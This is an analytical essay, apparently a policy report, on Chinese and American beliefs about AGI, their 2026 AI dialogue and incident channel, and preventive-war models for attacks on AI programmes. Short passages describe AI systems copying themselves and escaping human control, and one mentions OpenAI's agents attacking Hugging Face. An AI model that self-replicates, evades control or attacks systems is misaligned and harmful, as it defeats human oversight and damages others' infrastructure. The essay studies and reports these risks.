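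The debate dates from early 2025. Its writers said they would change their minds if the government or large investors pooled resources while their public tone changed. Graylin and Paul Triolo, both of the Asia Society, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and its value rests partly on the expectation that the state will guarantee its success. That is a small part of what the writers described, since a stake in one company is still far from a national project.

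### One term with two meanings

The two debaters also disagree about 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. It can mean either AI with human-level ability or general-purpose AI, which includes any system, such as a chatbot, that does many tasks. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for developing 通用人工智能. The believer points out that ChatGPT had just appeared and AGI was "all anyone was talking about".

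Sceptics look at how the Party and government used the term afterwards. Party newspapers often explain what high-level announcements mean. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily contrasted the term with specialised AI and described systems that could do several tasks and were still at an early stage. The industry ministry then used the term in a funding round that also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse. The AGI projects in that round aimed to build data centres with 1,024 GPUs, the processors that train AI, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

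This is fairly convincing for 2023. By February 2025, however, Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, was writing in People's Daily of a transition from "weak" to "strong" AI, and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, suggests that anyone asking whether China takes AGI seriously should say what they mean by AGI and which people in China they have in mind. Her *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners use the term as a joke about hype.

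The current five-year plan, from March 2026, is harder for the sceptic to explain. It encourages work on robots, AI agents, swarms and systems that combine text with images and sound, then calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence promotes "general-purpose large models" alongside industry-specific ones. The Chinese text uses a different term for general-purpose models, 通用大模型, than for AGI. Qian concludes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the drafters treated the two as separate things, so "general-purpose AI" is no longer a safe translation of the Chinese term for AGI.

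She seems right about the wording, but the sentence says little about a race. "Explore" is a weak verb in a plan full of targets, the drafters gave no date, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Xi's April 2025 Politburo study session on AI shows the same pattern. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI will need to perceive and act in the physical world, gave the briefing, but Chan found no mention of AGI in the session. Qian sums up the leadership as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". (To be "AGI-pilled" is to be convinced that AGI is coming within years and will transform the world.)

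Some researchers think China is serious about AGI. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, argued in October 2025 that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. One critic, the translator of Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the Chinese army's newspaper, thinks much of Johnson's evidence makes more sense if the Chinese term for AGI is read as "general-purpose AI". By contrast, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology list misreading of the Chinese term first among the misconceptions they set out to correct in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*.

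Hannas and Chang's stronger evidence comes from *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), which reports that leading state-funded institutes are looking for routes to AGI other than large language models, including giving AI a body. An analyst who measured Chinese ambition only by the size of chatbots and data centres would miss that work. But the institutes' existence does not show that the leadership expects them to succeed soon.

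### What the companies want

Chinese company founders are much less guarded. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has spoken of researching superintelligence and aiming to "lead the world". Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal. He expects it to have more than 80% of human capabilities. Because wages make up about half of global economic output, he also expects it to create the world's largest industry.

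Wu's reasons are commercial, and founders also talk about AGI to attract staff, customers and investors. Still, a company that spends years trying to build AGI could succeed, whatever its motives. Graylin found that Chinese labs usually define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. People who think of AGI as a very capable worker have less reason to fear a rival having it than people who think it could disarm a nuclear power.

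Chinese researchers also have their own ideas about how AI will improve itself. In American labs the usual picture is software that writes better software, faster and faster. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect a slower loop that runs through the physical world:

1. A model learns from images and sound as well as text.
2. It builds a "world model", which predicts what will happen if it acts.
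3. It acts through a robot or another machine.
4. It learns from the result and starts again.

Wu argues that a model cannot keep improving on existing data alone, because that data contains only what people have already expressed. Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese AI research at Tsinghua University, expects AI to learn first from conversations with people, then by acting in virtual worlds, and finally by acting in the physical world.

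The view that AI self-improvement depends on robots in factories affects the risk of war. If it is right, self-improvement will take years, and no country will suddenly find its rival decades ahead. Chinese officials who accept this view have less reason to panic about American software. But Qian thinks Chinese researchers came to it partly because they lack chips. China makes robots and machinery on a huge scale, so it would have an advantage if AI needed physical experience to improve. A belief held partly because it is convenient could weaken if American software visibly started improving itself quickly.

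Some Chinese labs already do what American researchers would call recursive self-improvement, without using the term. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring more about sales than AGI, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian doubts that the labs are hiding their aims, because automating code is useful whatever a company thinks about AGI. But she warns that Western analysts who search documents for "AGI" or "self-improvement" will misjudge how hard China is pushing to advance AI.

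By July 2026 one company was openly using the American idea. Mint reported that Tang told Z.ai's staff the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including work on how AI systems make decisions.

### What Chinese military writers discuss

Statements by officials and companies leave out the views of the people who would have to plan an attack. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with links to the PLA. Most were about using AI to find and hit targets faster, and many of the rest were about supplies. The articles contained little about escalation, AI that escapes human control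 or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, all of which Western specialists often write about.

The PLA does see AI as a way to overtake the United States. One professor at its National University of Defense Technology wrote of creating a new "generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Other scholars there warned that a "hegemonic country", meaning the United States, would intervene abroad more readily if it had autonomous battlefield weapons, because it would risk fewer of its own soldiers. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that in 2026 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, called the use of AI in the American and Israeli war against Iran a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

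PLA authors worry about scarce combat data, officers who don't understand AI, and models that make things up. Takagi (2025) read more than 370 PLA Daily articles for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* and found similar worries alongside high hopes.

The exception is a January 2025 article in PLA Daily by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Both work at China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders, and Hu designed its first large computer wargaming system. They clearly mean AGI, because they write out the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI" throughout. They reject the idea that AGI would only make existing weapons better, and ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves.

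Rong and Hu come closest to the fears of AI-focused analysts when they discuss stability. They write that AGI might reduce mistakes about an enemy's strength but could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence becomes "striking first", so each side has more reason to fear the other. They add that armies with no experience of AGI could easily overestimate what an enemy's AGI can do. They end by telling readers to learn to work with AGI and guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack.

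This is very close to Fearon's worry about mutual fear in a crisis. It is further from MAIM, because Rong and Hu write about armies fighting wars with AGI and never propose attacking a laboratory to prevent AGI from being developed. Neither the RAND review nor their article shows PLA writers expecting American superintelligence to disempower China, which is where Delaney's version of the MAIM argument, written for IAPS, starts.

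One article is limited evidence of what Beijing believes, and Rong and Hu's had no visible sequel. Its translator says that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying and installing DeepSeek's models. An editor's note printed with the article also suggests patience, saying that people who think they are 90% of the way to AGI tend to find they have barely covered 10%.

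However, silence about AGI in public journals is weak evidence of Beijing's views. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may lack interest or may keep sensitive subjects for classified journals, among other possible reasons. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found little evidence in 2025 of a government push for AGI, also said he could not see into China's defence sector. Published sources can show that AGI is not a common theme among Chinese officers, but they cannot rule out that a small group near Xi has discussed it.

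### Reactions to the American models of 2026

Beijing's actions may be better evidence of its beliefs than journal articles are. Anthropic's Mythos, which can find security flaws in software by itself, alarmed Beijing when it came out in 2026. Officials pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had done so, according to Mint. Graylin and colleagues note that Beijing was also considering tighter export controls on advanced Chinese models. However, the heads of Chinese labs said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing theirs.

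The Chinese government appears to take AI seriously as a source of power and to think it can catch up. Its response to Mythos was to build the same thing, as states usually do when a rival fields a useful new weapon. Nothing public suggests that Chinese leaders saw Mythos as a step toward an American victory that they had to prevent. They do seem to respond quickly to a capability they can see, even if they pay less attention to forecasts.

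In a September essay, Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development while keeping the American lead over China as large as possible. A foreign ministry spokesman called American talk of a slowdown "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War plan to hold back a rival. The nationalist newspaper Global Times said Amodei's essay had a "hidden agenda", according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down, but that they still had plenty to discuss.

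Chen's September article listed six dangers from AI. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces might use foreign AI models to spread messages that threaten the Party's rule. The others included attacks on infrastructure, theft of data, American limits on technology exports and the use of AI in war. At least in the published summaries, he did not list the danger that the United States would use superintelligence to dominate the rest of the world. An intelligence chief who expected AGI to decide the rivalry would probably have listed it, though he might have left it out to avoid frightening his readers.

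Chinese officials discuss sudden jumps in AI, mostly as a safety problem. In its 2025 safety framework, China's internet regulator warned that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", copy itself and compete with people for control. Many AI-focused analysts have similar fears. Xi said in July 2026 that people must always keep AI under control. Triolo saw this as a major change in Chinese thinking about safety, while Graylin found that loss of control was still largely absent from the labs' priorities.

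The regulator's warning weakens the claim that Chinese officials have never considered anything like superintelligence, but it does not show that they expect the United States to gain from it. An AI that nobody controls would endanger both countries, and a government that feared it might want to negotiate. If officials came to think that Americans could control such a system and use it against China, they would have a reason to stop the Americans.

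### A late change of mind

Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a CNAS panel in 2025 why American progress in AI had not already destabilised relations with China. He said that if he were Xi and had heard American AI companies' predictions, he would find even a small American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered, according to Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*.

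China specialists say that Xi does not believe the companies' predictions, or at least not their timetable. On this view, he does not expect the large shift in power that, in Fearon's theory, could give him a reason to fight a preventive war. This lowers the risk of war for as long as he remains unconvinced. It also means that many AI-focused arguments about Chinese behaviour depend on a belief that Beijing does not yet hold.

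This answer's weakness is that it describes only the present. Ames and Cole are estimating what leaders will believe once AGI has arrived or is plainly close, when the evidence will be much stronger than it was in 2026. Cole could be right that almost nobody in the Chinese leadership today expects a decisive AGI and still be wrong to put the later figure at 10%. Reading more five-year plans will not settle this, because the plans cannot show how Chinese leaders would react to evidence they have not seen.

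It could also be more dangerous for Beijing to become convinced about AGI late than early. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, was glad in December 2025 that China did not seem AGI-pilled, but he warned that the later a country comes to something, the more it suffers for the delay. If Chinese leaders became convinced in 2026, they would have time to buy chips, build data centres and negotiate limits while American companies still had rivals. A few months before AGI, they would have little time for any of that, and could give in, try to make a deal from a weak position, or use force. As Mazarr notes, great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

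If Beijing came to believe it was in a race to AGI only very late, war might become less likely again. Once AGI was running in many data centres, an attack would not get rid of it, and the United States might already have used it to improve its defences. The most dangerous period is therefore after Chinese leaders decide they cannot catch up and before they decide it is too late to stop the Americans. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether it would exist.

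In the earlier table, Cole's total rose from 10.1% to 11.8% when it used Ames's figures for what leaders would believe and do. Cole could accept those figures without changing views on the technology or on what Beijing believes now, if Cole came to expect that strong evidence would convince Beijing late and that leaders convinced late would be quick to attack.

Chinese leaders could also change their minds for bad reasons. Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often read China's official plans as if China had already carried them out. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about American companies, whose leaders regularly say that automated researchers or superintelligence are a few years away. If Beijing wrongly believed these predictions, it might consider an attack to stop something that was not about to happen. The earlier arithmetic leaves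 this case out because its first step requires AGI to be real or plainly close.

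## How Washington sees AI, and what it has agreed with Beijing

Chinese officials can learn what Americans expect from AI by listening to the US government as well as AI companies. Much of the government's language about an AI race came from the companies, and successive administrations have used it for different purposes.

### How companies brought the race to Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

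Other companies used China to argue against regulation or to win military contracts. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

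The argument also shaped policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote the MAIM proposal, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the next month, some senior officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it lasting dominance. They used the word "race" much as AI-focused analysts do.

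Companies' interest in the race narrative doesn't make it false, and Transformer accepts that some of its advocates are sincere. The article's account is more credible because it criticizes a policy network that Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, helped fund. But the article shows only where the narrative came from, and whether China is racing depends on the evidence about Beijing.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

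The most explicit official call for a race came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

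The report offered almost no evidence for Helberg's claim. Its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended the race. The best-known Chinese document on the subject, the 2017 plan, set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. That was only slightly more than market analysts expected in 2024, and far less than a government would expect if it thought AGI was coming.

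Critics also found basic errors. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. It defined AGI as "as good as or better than" human ability in all cognitive domains, but also said it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme cannot aim at both, because a system that only matched people would meet the first description but not the second.

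Some critics compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large buildup. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had dozens.

The comparison is a fair warning about weak evidence, but the Commission's defenders can reasonably reply that a Chinese decision to race toward AGI would probably be recent and secret, so a plan from 2017 is weak evidence about it. Mistakes about product names also don't change how important AGI would be. The AGI claim is harder to settle than the missile gap because it depends on China's intentions, which intelligence agencies can't count as they eventually could Soviet missiles. The Commission should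 still have said that it was guessing.

### The Trump administration's race

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but mostly changed what it meant by winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", not China's.

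The two goals lead to opposite policies on chips. If the race is to build AGI, the United States should keep advanced chips away from China, as Biden's officials tried to do and as Anthropic still urges. If the race is for customers, the view preferred by Nvidia, which sells the chips, then selling them to China makes sense because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

They also have different implications for war. A country that loses a contest for customers is poorer than it hoped, but it keeps its nuclear weapons and its independence, so it has little reason to attack. Only a race to a decisive advantage creates the commitment problem. On the administration's stated view, the race is less dangerous than the one Biden's officials feared.

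But foreign governments can't easily tell which race American officials mean. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. One Chinese participant told the group that this opening made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

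### What officials mean by "super intelligence"

In 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI "super intelligence", or "SI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes this as Trump's "new and preferred term for the technology". Trump and his officials mostly use the term for the AI that people already have, whereas AI-focused analysts use it for something that does not yet exist.

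Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both use "SI", short for superintelligence, for AI that already exists. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that "Americans invented SI" and that it was already "unleashing extraordinary prosperity", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bessent uses the term for the Chinese models that hackers already use.

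Trump also seems to have put the new term into an old slogan. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins SI wins" at a press conference on 20 November. If he is only swapping terms, the slogan is about AI in general.

The slogan could still do harm, because it fits the race narrative and Trump has not said what the winner would get. His other comments suggest he is thinking of money more than military power. He told Fox News that he would accept "reasonable" regulation but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

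Trump says SI is already making people rich, but other Americans use "superintelligence" in the analysts' sense. On 22 November Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". In it he asks how people could keep control of a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", VOA reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to ban artificial superintelligence.

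American readers can usually work out which meaning a speaker intends, but Chinese analysts have more difficulty. Americans struggle with 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, for the same reason. An analyst who took "whoever wins SI wins" literally could conclude that the US president believes a decisive strategic advantage is possible and intends to get one. If that interpretation reached Xi, it would raise the risk of war, even though Trump probably meant something vaguer.

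### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments reached one agreement about AI under Biden, affirming in 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Talks under Trump began with his visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Neither government's account of that summit explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Beijing soon confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported.

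By July the governments had announced few details, and people on each side were describing the talks as an advantage over the other. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, said the talks would show Washington "where China is going" in AI and help it understand Chinese vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the race (Asia Times, 2026).

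Beijing had its own reasons to talk. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, thinks Chinese officials worry that American companies will build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Anthropic's Mythos was a recent example.

The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published a list of outcomes, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted, and Beijing published its own through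 Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
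| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | Not on the list |
| Human control of AI | Not on the list | Not on the list, but Xi raised it in the talks |

The governments clearly agreed on the dialogue and the channel, since the wording is otherwise almost identical, but they did not agree on the term for AI. When reporters asked about it, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed the term to Washington, saying that Beijing "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

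The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". The line on human control comes from the same account. Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel and could matter more in a crisis at sea.

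The governments have not said which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the AI channel. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai AI conference with Graylin, told VOA in October that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without such rules, neither government could rely on learning about incidents to pass on. They would then have to agree on a threshold and find technical staff to run the channel.

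### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in data centres abroad. Two Chinese ministries objected. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads on relations with China, therefore helped both to set up the dialogue and to tighten the controls.

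Experts had expected the next round of the AI dialogue to take place around the APEC summit. Reports from Shenzhen describe an hour-long meeting between the leaders on 19 November that covered AI, trade and Taiwan, but it is unclear whether the AI dialogue was also held. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

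The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

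These versions would restrict armies very differently. Under the broad version, a person would have to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, so a drone could not choose its own target. Under the narrow version, a person would only have to be involved in launching a major operation, so a general could order an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their targets. On 30 September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would fit easily with the narrow version but not with the broad one.

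VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but the part quoted in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) is about nuclear war, which the leaders said "cannot be won and must never be fought". China's account of the Xi–Trump meeting, in Global Times, mentions human control of AI but not military decisions.

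Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment, or Beijing may have accepted the commitment but preferred not to publish it. Either way, outsiders should not treat it as binding on the PLA. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub says the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He supports the understanding because he fears that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

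Bessent also insisted the understanding had nothing to do with competition. "We must stay ahead," he said, calling Chinese models dangerous and claiming that any AI-based attack comes from them. The July attack on Hugging Face contradicts that claim, because OpenAI's agents carried it out.

### How each group reads the record

An analyst who expects AGI can find a lot of encouragement in the diplomacy of 2026. Miles Brundage had complained in 2025 that he saw little preparation for AI crises, and in early 2026 the two governments had no AI dialogue under Trump. By late November the presidents had discussed AI at three summits, agreed to create a channel for emergencies, and, according to the American account, talked about superintelligence. On this reading, officials are starting to see the stakes because of the capabilities of models like Mythos.

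Specialists on China and on security tend to find the same events familiar. War on the Rocks describes the September agreement as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The agreement is not arms control, because it has no limits on AI, verification or enforcement, and it leaves the balance of AI power unchanged.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up such measures while remaining enemies. They opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces that a 2011 agreement required it to give other European countries.

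Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. In his view, the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This belief gives Beijing a reason to refuse limits, but it also means Chinese leaders are not yet desperate enough to attack.

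China specialists would also read parts of the September text that have nothing to do with AI. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, both governments added the word "respect". Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect includes each country's territorial integrity and core interests, which for Beijing means Taiwan, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The added word may therefore matter more to a China specialist than the new dialogue.

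The specialists' reading fits the record better. If each government feared that the other would gain a decisive advantage from AI, they would probably be discussing how to limit or inspect each other's most advanced systems, or promising not to attack each other's data centres. Instead, they agreed to exchange views and report accidents, which both would want even if they thought of AI as an ordinary technology with some dangerous uses. But the AI-focused reading could still prove right about where the talks are heading. Governments usually start with small steps, and the first Cold War hotline came nine years before the first treaty limiting nuclear arms.

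In Fearon's terms, the channel helps with the information problem. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick call could convince Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel does nothing about the commitment problem, because a phone line can't guarantee how the United States would behave after winning an AI race. So it should reduce the risk of a war that starts by mistake more than the risk of the preventive war that many AI-focused analysts fear.

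The diplomacy could even raise Ames's estimate of war risk once the language that came with it is included. Suppose better contact lowers the chance that leaders who believe AGI is decisive would attack from 20% to 18%. If nothing else changes, Ames's total risk of war falls from 15.4% to 14.9%. But if repeated talk of winning "SI" also raises the chance that leaders come to hold that belief from 50% to 60%, the total rises to 15.8%. Cole starts from much smaller figures for both steps, and similar changes would leave Cole's total at 10.1%.

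## Would leaders attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

The last step in Ames's route to war over AGI is the attack. Ames thinks there is a 20% chance that leaders who believed a rival's AGI would be decisive would attack, and Cole thinks 5%. No country has gone to war to stop another's AI programme, so neither figure rests on direct evidence. The closest substitutes are theories of preventive war, game models, and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes.

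### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash built a framework of the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*):

1. What leaders expect the shift in the balance of power to look like, including its size, its speed and how long it would last.
2. How well the available kinds of attack would work.
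3. What those attacks would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival would make "excessive coercive demands", even if it never invaded.

An example with invented figures shows how the variables combine. A government values its independence at 100 points and would lose all of them in a general war. If it attacked its rival's AI programme, it would lose 5 points through limited retaliation and sanctions, plus 100 points multiplied by the chance of a general war. Its gain would be 100 points multiplied by the chance that the rival's AGI would give it a decisive lead, the chance that the rival would use that lead to subjugate others, and the share of the danger that the attack would remove. The leader in the first row of the table holds all the beliefs that favour an attack, and each of the other leaders differs from the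 first in one respect.

| Leader | Chance of a decisive lead | Chance the rival would use it | Danger the attack removes | Chance of general war | Gain | Cost | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 36 | 15 | Yes |
| Doubts that AGI is decisive | 20% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 8 | 15 | No |
| Thinks an attack would only cause a delay | 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 7.2 | 15 | No |
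| Trusts the rival more | 90% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 9 | 15 | No |
| Expects escalation | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 36 | 45 | No |

Only the convinced leader attacks, and changing any one of the four beliefs would prevent the attack. But that leader would still attack a nuclear power if the chance of general war were 30%. Burdette and Demelash have this kind of leader in mind when they write that states "might roll the iron dice". Such leaders expect a permanent shift that leaves them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and also think they can use force without starting a general war.

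Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms, as does the report RAND published from their research, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They think the probability is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if the change comes quickly and the first country keeps its lead. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can then hope to catch up.

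Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war is relatively more likely when a country that already has AGI attacks to keep its rivals from getting it. Most AI-focused writers instead imagine China falling behind and attacking the United States to prevent an American monopoly on AGI. One likely reason for the difference in risk is that the country with AGI has seen what it can do, while a country that is behind has to act on a forecast. AGI might also make the attack more likely to work and retaliation less harmful. If they are right, an American attack on a Chinese programme deserves at least as much attention as a Chinese attack on an American one, since the United States was ahead in 2026.

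Clark concludes from the framework that "AGI-pilled" leaders are the most likely to attack, so people who explain powerful AI to governments may be raising the risk of war. But keeping governments ignorant isn't obviously safer, because a late change of mind could be more dangerous than an early one. Leaders can also hold one of the framework's beliefs without the others. If a briefing persuaded Xi that AGI was coming but that a strike would delay it by only a few months, he would move from the second row of the table to the third and still not attack.

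### Ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller's advice on averting an attack is based on his view that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. According to Mitre and colleagues' summary of his chapter, fear of an AGI-enabled first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups:

- Protect and pre-empt: harden and hide AI facilities and make them easier to replace, so that an attack looks unlikely to work.
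- Threaten and respond: promise retaliation, so that an attack looks too expensive.
- Reassure and reward: offer transparency or shared technology, so that leaving the rival alone looks better than attacking it.

In the invented example, any one of the three approaches could stop the convinced leader from attacking. Protection would have to reduce the danger that an attack would remove, from 50% to below 21%. Threats would have to raise the chance of general war above 31%. Reassurance would have to lower the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival would abuse its lead from 80% to below a third.

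Retaliation is a poor deterrent against attacks that nobody can trace. A missile strike is obvious, but Mueller points out that a government could hide its role in a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Suppose the convinced leader considers covert sabotage that removes 10% of the danger, has a 2% chance of starting a general war, and loses one more point if it fails quietly. The gain is 7.2 points and the loss is 3, so this leader would prefer sabotage to doing nothing. Covert sabotage may be the main thing that governments have to fear. Whether it leads to war depends on what the victim does after finding out.

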